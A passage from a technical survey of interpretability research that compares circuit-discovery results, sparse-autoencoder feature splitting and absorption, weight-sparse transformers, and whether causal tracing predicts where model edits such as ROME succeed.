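A study of a different task seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that determines whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with something like a storm. They applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and kept the smallest circuit in each model with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

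They then removed the whole circuit and searched the rest of the network for a substitute. The best one, found in GPT-2, had a faithfulness of 0.0004. The circuits were also stable, since those found with three different samples of sentences shared 80% to 100% of their union.

A second experiment helps reconcile this with the many sheaves for IOI. When Punzo and colleagues removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the search still found no circuit with a faithfulness above 0.06. The full circuit in GPT-2 has 1,342 connections, so losing this small part is enough to explain the failure. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP, and any route that depends on the first MLP's information about the words would be impaired without it.

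The two searches also had different rules for reusing edges. Chen and colleagues penalised reuse, while Punzo and colleagues prohibited it. If all circuits for a task share a few unavoidable edges, a search that penalises reuse can still find many circuits, but one that prohibits it will find none. The IOI results fit this account, because excluding just three edges stopped the search from finding an accurate sheaf. To test whether the rest of the animacy circuit is replaceable, a researcher could keep the 20 connections and penalise the reuse of the others.

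Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out every kind of redundancy. A backup may be spread over too many edges for the search to find, or may appear only with a different score or set of sentences.

### Circuits depend on the examples

A circuit can also vary because the examples used to find it don't all rely on the same mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and must then name the object in one of the boxes. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B, and measured their faithfulness on each task:

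| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task's examples, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks does well on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. Its precision measured against the addition circuit is therefore 43%. More than half of its edges are outside the addition circuit, which cannot be inferred from its faithfulness.

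The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI, changing the sentence structure, the difficulty or the subject matter. They tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5 for recalling the first of several objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

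These failures don't all mean that the model has separate mechanisms. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the harder variant may need all the edges the easier one needs plus a few more. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the loss exceeded the variation between samples of test prompts. They didn't include variation between repeated runs of circuit discovery, so some failures could be due to which edges a particular run happened to select. Edge overlap only weakly separates pairs that failed in both directions (median 45%) from pairs that succeeded in both (median 54%).

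The animacy circuits show the same dependence. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the possible answers, the full models still answered correctly 84% to 94% of the time, but the original circuits did so only 5% to 52% of the time.

The permitted error also affects how many answers count as correct. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, examined a published circuit of 148 neurons that produces walking in a simulated fly. When they permitted a loss of 0.05 on their scale, it was the only sufficient circuit of its size that they found, but at 0.10, others of about the same size also qualified.

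### Precision and recall with several right answers

Researchers can still use precision and recall when a task has several circuits, but they have to choose which set of edges to compare against. One option is the core, the edges that all or most of the circuits share. Another is the union, every edge that appears in at least one circuit.

Suppose three known circuits have ten edges each. Four edges are in all three, and the other six in each circuit are in no other. The core then has 4 edges and the union has 4 + 18 = 22. If a method returns exactly the second circuit, its scores depend on the target:

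| Target | Edges in target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First circuit | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Second circuit | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Core | 4 | 40% | 100% |
| Union | 22 | 100% | 45% |

Two of these figures are useful whichever circuit the method finds. Recall against the core shows whether the method found the edges that all the known circuits share, and precision against the union shows whether it added edges that no known circuit contains. The other two are less informative, because precision against the core can be low simply because the method returned a complete circuit, and recall against the union can be low simply because it returned only one.

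Researchers have to estimate both targets from imperfect runs. Suppose a method keeps each edge that the task needs with a probability of 90% and each irrelevant edge with a probability of 3%, independently in each run. In a network with 32,000 irrelevant edges, five runs would give:

| Rule for including an edge | Needed edges included | Irrelevant edges included |
|---|---|---|
| Found in all five runs | 59% | 0 |
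| Found in at least three runs | 99% | about 8 |
| Found in any run | nearly 100% | about 4,500 |

The strict rule excludes any edge that a single run misses, so with twenty runs it would keep only 12% of the needed edges. The union, by contrast, collects more irrelevant edges with every run. The twenty IOI sheaves together cover 23% of GPT-2's edges, so a random selection of edges would have a precision of about 23% against their union. A majority rule is a good compromise, which may explain why the looser core worked so much better in the Pythia models.

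Interchangeable edges complicate all three rules. Suppose a task needs either edge p or edge q, and each run keeps one of them at random. After five runs, there is a 15 in 16 chance that the strict core contains neither edge and so can't perform the task. The majority core will contain exactly one and will work, but which one depends on chance. The union will usually contain both, but it won't show that one is enough. A more accurate reference would list p and q as alternatives and count the requirement as met when a method selects either.

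## Can other units or sparser networks make locations both tight and complete?

A method can also return a poor location because of the units it has to choose from. If superposition makes one neuron take part in several functions, any list of neurons that covers one function also includes parts of the others. To avoid this, some researchers describe the network's activity in new units, hoping that each will correspond to a single concept. Others train networks with so few connections that each neuron can take part in only a few computations.

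### Training a sparse autoencoder

The usual source of new units is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns from the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector x, often from the residual stream, and computes the values f of a much larger set of units, called latents. It then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a latent fires on an input if its value is above zero. The encoder W_enc determines when each latent fires. The decoder W_dec gives each latent a direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. Training minimises

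‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises latent activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few latents. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the latents' values tiny and their directions long. Another design, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest latents on each input instead of penalising activity. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on an input, and the SAE's width is its total number of latents.

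For latents, precision and recall usually count inputs rather than parts of the network. If a latent seems to stand for "starts with S", its precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that start with S, and its recall is the share of tokens starting with S that it fires on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this idea in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat the concept and the latent as two sets of inputs, and count the inputs the latent misses together with those it wrongly includes.

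Their theory shows that certain latents can't capture some concepts, however well the SAE is trained. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that three inputs lie on a line at 1, 2 and 3. If the concept is the input at 2 alone, one latent can't isolate it, but two can if one fires above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, because they fire together only at 2. If the concept consists of 1 and 3, any latent that fires on both also fires on 2, so requiring several such latents to fire together doesn't exclude 2. One latent for 1 and another for 3 would jointly cover the concept, but the analyst would have to know that they belong together.

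### Splitting

A wider SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and others. Suppose a text has 100 mathematical tokens, 60 about algebra and 40 about geometry, and each latent fires on exactly its own tokens. The algebra latent then has 100% precision for mathematics but only 60% recall. The two latents together have 100% recall.

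Chanin and colleagues found a real case of a split concept in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, where one latent fired on tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with uppercase "L". To detect splits, they train a simple classifier on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent clearly improves the classifier, the concept is probably split. They don't consider such splits a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify and a researcher may prefer the finer distinction.

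Narrow SAEs have the opposite weakness. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical image models, compared SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. The smallest SAE's latents were broader and harder to interpret, while the largest SAE split its latents further and had many more that never fired. The researchers chose a factor of 16.

### Why the penalty rewards absorption

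Absorption is more harmful than splitting because it leaves gaps in a latent that looks complete. A latent for "starts with S" may fire on "sun" and "silver" but not on "short", because a latent specific to "short" encodes its first letter instead. An analyst who checks only the tokens where the general latent fires will miss these gaps.

The sparsity penalty causes this whenever a specific feature occurs only together with a general one. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activation is p on other S-words and p + c on "short". An SAE with two latents can rebuild both exactly in two ways. It can give p and c a latent each, so that both fire on "short". Or it can point its second latent in the direction of p + c, so that this latent fires alone on "short". Since p + c has length √2, the second latent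 needs a value of √2, or 1.41. Suppose that 25 tokens start with S and 5 of them are "short":

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents firing on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of their values on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Sum over all 25 tokens | 30 | 27.1 |
| Precision of the general latent | 100% | 100% |
| Recall of the general latent | 100% | 80% |

Reconstruction is perfect in both columns, so training favours the one with the lower sum, which is absorption. The general latent's recall then falls by a fifth, while its precision is unchanged.

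Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy experiment with the same proportions. They trained an SAE with four latents on data made from four features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the rarer feature's latent encoded the common feature's direction as well as its own.

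Absorption can also be partial. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, let α be the share of the general feature that the specific latent takes over. In the example above, the sum on "short" becomes

(1 − α) + √(α² + 1)

which is 2 at α = 0, 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1. Each further step lowers the penalty. In a TopK SAE there is no gain until absorption is complete, because both latents still fire at α = 0.5. At α = 1 the general latent drops out, which leaves a place free for another latent.

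### Measured precision and recall

To measure the problem in real models, Chanin and colleagues tested how well SAE latents identify the first letter of a token, a task where the right answer is always known. They used published SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations, then chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

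SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and the reverse was true at a high L0. A cutoff on a ranked list produces the same trade-off, but here the researcher makes the choice before training. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, since the results also varied from letter to letter.

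The "short" example comes from one of these SAEs. Its main latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81, which could mean, for instance, 100% precision and 68% recall. This latent did not fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of letter information. When Chanin and colleagues ablated it, the model's preference for the right letter fell sharply. The ablation no longer had a significant effect when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed along the probe. The missing recall therefore matters, because a circuit built from the "starts with S" latent would leave out the unit that carries this information for "short".

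Strong pressure for sparsity can also produce latents that are too broad. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, in which apple, banana and pear share a direction v and each adds a component of its own with length a. Suppose that k of them are active at once and that every firing latent costs λ. One latent for each costs λk and leaves no error. A single latent for v costs λ but leaves an error of a²k. The broad latent is therefore cheaper when

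λ ≥ a²k / (k − 1)

With a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active fruits and 0.33 for four. There is no threshold for one active fruit, because the broad latent saves nothing. A token has only one identity, which may explain why specific latents took over from general ones in the first-letter tests, rather than the reverse.

*HiPACE* calls this merging into the broad latent "absorption", whereas Chanin and colleagues use the word for the opposite change. The separate fruit latents in *HiPACE*'s comparison already contain the shared direction v, so they are absorbing latents in Chanin and colleagues' sense. The formula matched simulated data closely, but this is weak support because the simulation compared the same two costs. Better evidence comes from SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, where word families not used to design the test showed the predicted relationship, with correlations of −0.61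 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11 after allowing for family size. These correlations support the predicted ordering of families, but not the exact threshold. *HiPACE* also notes that absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense gets worse as SAEs get wider, so a larger dictionary does not fix missing recall.

### Do newer designs help?

Several newer SAEs discourage absorption. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. A dictionary too small to include a latent for "short" has to represent the word's first letter with its general latent for words starting with "s". OrtSAE penalises latents whose directions are similar, such as those for p and p + c.

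Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, adds a penalty computed over a batch of inputs. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared values over the batch, then adds the results for pairs of latents with similar directions. In the example with 25 tokens, this sum is √25 + √5 = 7.24 for separate latents and √20 + √10 = 7.63 for full absorption. But it is only 7.07 at α = 1/3, so minimising the sum alone would lead to a little absorption. C²R also multiplies the sum by the squared similarity of the two directions, which is zero for separate latents, so the complete penalty is lowest without absorption.

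Jin and colleagues compared these designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All had 65,536 latents, about 28 times the width of the residual stream, with about 100 active per token. The absorption rate measures how often a general first-letter latent fails to fire when a token-specific one takes its place. The reconstruction score would be 1 if replacing the activations with the SAE's output left the model's predictions unchanged. The values are averages over five training runs:

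| Design | Absorption rate | Latents needed per letter | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.19 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.07 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.04 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |

All three newer designs cut absorption by more than half compared with Batch TopK, a standard SAE that sets the number of active latents over a whole batch, but none eliminates it. The ranges for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so their order is uncertain. Jin and colleagues favour C²R because Matryoshka reconstructs the activations less well, but their reconstruction scores differ by only 0.003, and a researcher who cares most about recall might accept that loss. Splitting was rare in all four designs, at least on this task. The comparison covers only one width, so it doesn't show whether the newer designs keep their advantage as SAEs grow.

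Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE in *Tree SAE*. They assign specific latents to a general parent latent, and each can fire only when its parent does. If training assigns a latent for "short" to one for "starts with S", the general latent must fire on that word whenever the specific one does. Cao and colleagues report that their design matches or beats other SAEs on absorption and splitting.

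However, a parent that fires too widely can satisfy a rule about firing. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", that also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words passed as its child. Another latent had no recognisable meaning but fired on 20% of all tokens, so it qualified as the parent of almost any other latent. Both have perfect recall for their supposed children and poor precision for any concept. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to resemble the direction of the child's concept, which excludes both cases.

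Even a latent that matches a human concept perfectly may not be a unit the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests. Those tests therefore can't show that training has found the network's own features. Researchers need an intervention to show that, like the ablation of the "short" latent.

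### Latents in a protein model

SAEs also work on the protein models that biologists use, where annotations provide an independent check. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested 141 latents in one layer of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures, to find which were coherent enough to be worth explaining. For each latent, they gave a language model four stretches of protein on which the latent fired and one on which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right a fifth of the time, and the language model reached the passing mark of at least half for 17 latents.

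Residue precision, a simple count, predicted which latents passed. Jedryszek and Crook define it as the share of the residues a latent fires on that are the most common amino acid among them. If a latent fires on 100 residues and 80 are histidines, its residue precision is 80%. A cutoff of 50% selected 25 latents, 14 of which passed, for a filter precision of 56% and a recall of 82%. Jedryszek and Crook had expected to be able to filter latents by whether similar ones appeared in SAEs trained from other random starting points. That filter selected 17 latents, nine of which passed, for a precision and a recall of 53%.

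The result reflects the test as much as the latents. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted chose correctly in 36.3% of trials, slightly more often than the language model's 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 latents would have passed under it. The language model seems to have detected little more than repeated amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of residue precision only after seeing the results for these latents, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

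They then checked the explanations separately. A language model wrote a short description of each of the 17 latents, such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues", and the researchers checked protein annotations for the residues and sites each description named. Every claim about the type of amino acid held up, which is unsurprising because the language model had seen the amino acids. Claims about the biological context held up in 11 of the 16 cases they could test.

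The context claims were correct most often for the most selective latents. Ten of the 17 latents fired on at most 18% of their preferred amino acid, even with a lower threshold for firing, and the context claims held for nine of them. The claims held for only two of the six less selective latents with testable claims. One selective latent responds to the histidine in a three-residue motif of histidine, arginine and aspartate (HRD). In proteins with this motif, it fired on no other histidine. Its recall across all histidines is very low, but because it detects a motif, recall should be measured against the motif, where it found nine of 23 cases (39%). The latent is precise but misses most of the sites, and Jedryszek and Crook didn't test whether other latents absorbed the rest or whether Boltz-1 uses the latent at all.

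### Training a network with few connections

An SAE changes the description of a network but leaves its connections dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the connections themselves sparse in small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activity so that about a quarter of the units are active at any time.

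Their circuits have much smaller parts than those for IOI. A component, or node, is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a single dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that performs each one. The search resembles edge pruning, but it masks nodes instead of edges and minimises the task loss instead of the divergence from the full model's output. It either keeps a node or fixes the node's activity at its average over the training data. A switch between keeping and removing a node has no useful gradient, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The researchers set a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

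At any given target loss, the circuits in a sparse model had on average about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary for their tasks. When Gao and colleagues removed only a circuit's nodes from the full model, performance on that task fell severely.

The clearest example is a circuit for closing strings. In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same holds for single marks. The circuit works in two steps:

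1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in the whole network, so even here most of their connections lie outside the circuit. But with only 41 to examine, a researcher might find the nine without searching on task examples.

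A second circuit decides whether a list in Python should close with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. This suggests that the circuit may fail on long lists. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, which may fall below the threshold. Gao and colleagues tested the full model on long nested lists, and it failed as predicted. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

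### The price of sparsity

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, but they couldn't keep circuits interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense ones. Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best models.

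They therefore also tried to explain existing dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model they found the channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, changed its value, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker on a task that depends on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The bridge shows that the two models have related representations, but not that the dense model contains the same small circuit.

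### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A later replication, published informally, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but gave four reasons to doubt that those circuits show how the models work. Its weight-sparse models were trained on simple stories, and its three tasks included choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

- The search succeeded on a nonsense task. The researcher changed the right answers in the pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with an accuracy above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.
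- Circuits omitted important attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned head attends equally to every token, and works only because the channels that remain carry almost no signal except on names.
- Some nodes changed their role. One separated questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the full one.
- Circuits could fail on new examples. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. Many circuits seem to have learned to answer with the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

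Running the search on a nonsense task, which the network doesn't do, comes close to the control missing from Chen and colleagues' search for many IOI circuits. It shows that a pruning search can assemble a small working circuit from parts that don't perform the task in the intact model. The nonsense circuit is larger, which is some reassurance, but a researcher with a single circuit of 30 nodes couldn't tell from its size or accuracy whether the intact model uses it.

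Layer normalisation makes this kind of assembly easier, because it enlarges whatever pruning leaves in the residual stream. When the researcher held the scaling at its values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on pairs of names with the same gender in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this correction isn't enough.

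Gao and colleagues have partial answers to these objections. One test is to remove a circuit from the full model and check that the task fails. The nonsense circuit can't pass this test, because the full model doesn't do the nonsense task. The researchers also used the bracket circuit to correctly predict an unexpected failure of the full model. Neither test was part of the search, so both are stronger evidence than a low loss. But necessity doesn't show that a node has the same role inside and outside the circuit, and the successful prediction concerns one circuit that the researchers had examined by hand. They acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and say that full confidence would require a stricter one.

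The replication also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but made the search more likely to find misleading ones. Its author suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. Another proposal is to ablate random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. A circuit that works only because one particular set of removals happens to cancel out would then fail. These objections apply to the pruning method and do not settle whether sparse training makes a network's real mechanisms smaller.

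### Is density what makes circuits broad?

The sixteenfold difference is the most direct evidence that dense connections contribute to broad circuits, but some of the difference comes from how Gao and colleagues count edges. Their search removes nodes, and the circuit then includes every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. If ten neurons in a dense model each read from the same ten channels, they have 100 edges, many of which may hardly matter. If each neuron in a sparse model reads from two channels, ten neurons have 20 edges, so the edge counts would differ fivefold even if both circuits had the same nodes.

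The replication avoids this problem by counting nodes. Sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model on the pronoun and simplified IOI tasks. On the third task, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin. Density therefore seems to affect how many nodes a circuit needs as well as how many edges lie between them, but the size of the effect varies with the task.

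The comparison also doesn't isolate density. A sparse model has to be wider to match a dense model's loss, so it has more neurons to divide its features among. Gao and colleagues also restricted how many units could be active at once. The smaller circuits could result from fewer connections, less superposition, or both. Biologists can't vary these properties separately in a protein, but researchers could train networks that differ in only one of them, if they accept that the networks will then differ in ability.

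New units without sparse connections don't seem to produce small circuits. Gao and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to build circuits from SAE latents in dense models. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that clearer units still interact with many others in a dense network.

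Sparse networks still face a trade-off between a short list and a complete one. Some nodes still take part in several functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The pruning procedure also keeps some nodes that have almost no effect, and the researchers removed these by hand. Their simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but their description of the mechanism leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which together have 1,217 edges.

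## Do tighter locations make better edits?

Researchers locate functions partly so that they can change them. If they know which weights store a fact, they could correct or delete it by changing only those weights. Better locations should lead to better edits, so researchers can use editing to test localisation without a reference circuit.

### Three measures of an edit

Suppose a researcher edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Efficacy measures whether the model gives the new answer to the sentence used for the edit, and generalisation measures whether it also gives that answer under other wordings. Specificity, in the editing literature, refers to facts rather than components. It measures whether facts about other subjects stay the same, such as the location of another Seattle landmark.

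An edit to too narrow a location may not generalise to other phrasings of the same fact. Suppose a researcher wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. Component A supplies the city after "The Space Needle is in", component B supplies it after "To see the Space Needle, fly to", and component C helps to name the city of every landmark. If the researcher changes only A, the first sentence ends in "Paris" but the second still ends in "Seattle". A broader edit to all three components can correct both sentences, but the change to C may make the edit less specific by moving other landmarks to Paris as well. The researcher may be able to prevent this by also training on facts that should stay the same.

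### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that corrupts the input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the sentence's subject, here "Space Needle". The noise usually stops the model from giving the right answer. They then restore the original state at one token and layer to measure how much of the answer's probability depends on that state. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.92 in the original run, 0.02 with noise and 0.38 after the restoration, restoring that state recovers 0.36 of the lost 0.90, or 40%.

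The noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

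To test this, they wrote new facts into a single MLP layer with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k* is the pattern of neuron activity that the subject's name produces, averaged over several contexts. ROME then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes W so that k* produces v*. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

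(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C records how keys vary together in ordinary text. The fraction is 1 for k* itself. If it is 0.1 for another landmark, that landmark's output shifts by a tenth of the full change. An edit can therefore spare other facts stored in the same layer, so its specificity depends on the key as well as on the choice of layer.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false facts, which includes reworded prompts and prompts about similar subjects. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and generalisation is the same measure on the reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true answer is still more probable.

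| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning spread the new answer to similar subjects, while the limited version of fine-tuning often failed on reworded prompts. The contrast was sharper in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, with a specificity of 10.3% for fine-tuning and 78.9% for ROME. All three methods change a single layer, so the table compares editing methods rather than locations of different sizes.

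In another experiment, Meng and colleagues tested how location affects edits by applying ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which agreed with the average trace. When they edited attention in late layers instead, the model tended to repeat the new answer without generalising it.

### Does the trace predict the best layer?

Tracing and editing results can agree on average over many facts even if the trace for one fact is no guide to editing that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and edited each fact with ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible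 rise.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so within most layers there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with scores for rewordings and similar subjects. They also tried four editing methods on further problems, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.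 It helped most consistently when the task was to get the right answer from the model despite a noisy subject, which is almost the situation that tracing creates.

Later comparisons are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across LLaDA's layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98. In Dream it was 0.33, because edits also worked in many layers where tracing effects were small. These correlations compare layers rather than individual facts, so even the high value doesn't show that tracing can pick the right layer for a particular fact.

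The layer a trace identifies can also change with the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three sentences about the location of the Eiffel Tower leads to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but they raise a problem for any edit meant to generalise, because the researcher has to choose one location for all wordings.

Even when tracing helps, the gain may be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma3. Tracing improved efficacy, generalisation and specificity by less than half a point each. On a finer-grained test, it raised generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0 but lowered specificity from 19.8 to 17.4. The comparison does not include randomly chosen layers. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes choosing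 layers by gradients for the old and new facts instead of by tracing.

### Carrying a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing finds where a model carries information about a fact, while editing needs a place where a researcher can change the answer. These places can differ because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose that the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7 add 1, 3 and 1 to the logit for "Seattle", and nothing adds to the logit for "Paris". Restoring layer 6 has the largest effect, so tracing identifies that layer. But a researcher could also change the answer by editing layer 12 to add 8 to the logit for "Paris" whenever the subject is the Space Needle. "Paris" would then lead by 3, even though the three original MLPs would still add a total of 5 to "Seattle".

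A component that reads out a fact can also be a poor place to edit it. If the component copies the city of every landmark to the output, ablating it has a large effect on the Space Needle sentence, but changing it could also change the model's answers about other landmarks. The model may also use a different component to read out the same stored city when it answers a multiple-choice question, in which case the edit leaves that answer unchanged.

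### Successful edits at random locations

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They trained a classifier on the activity of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true from false answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding the average difference in activity between true and false answers to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful. The same procedure usually had little effect at 16 random heads, and the gap between the selected and random heads was highly significant.

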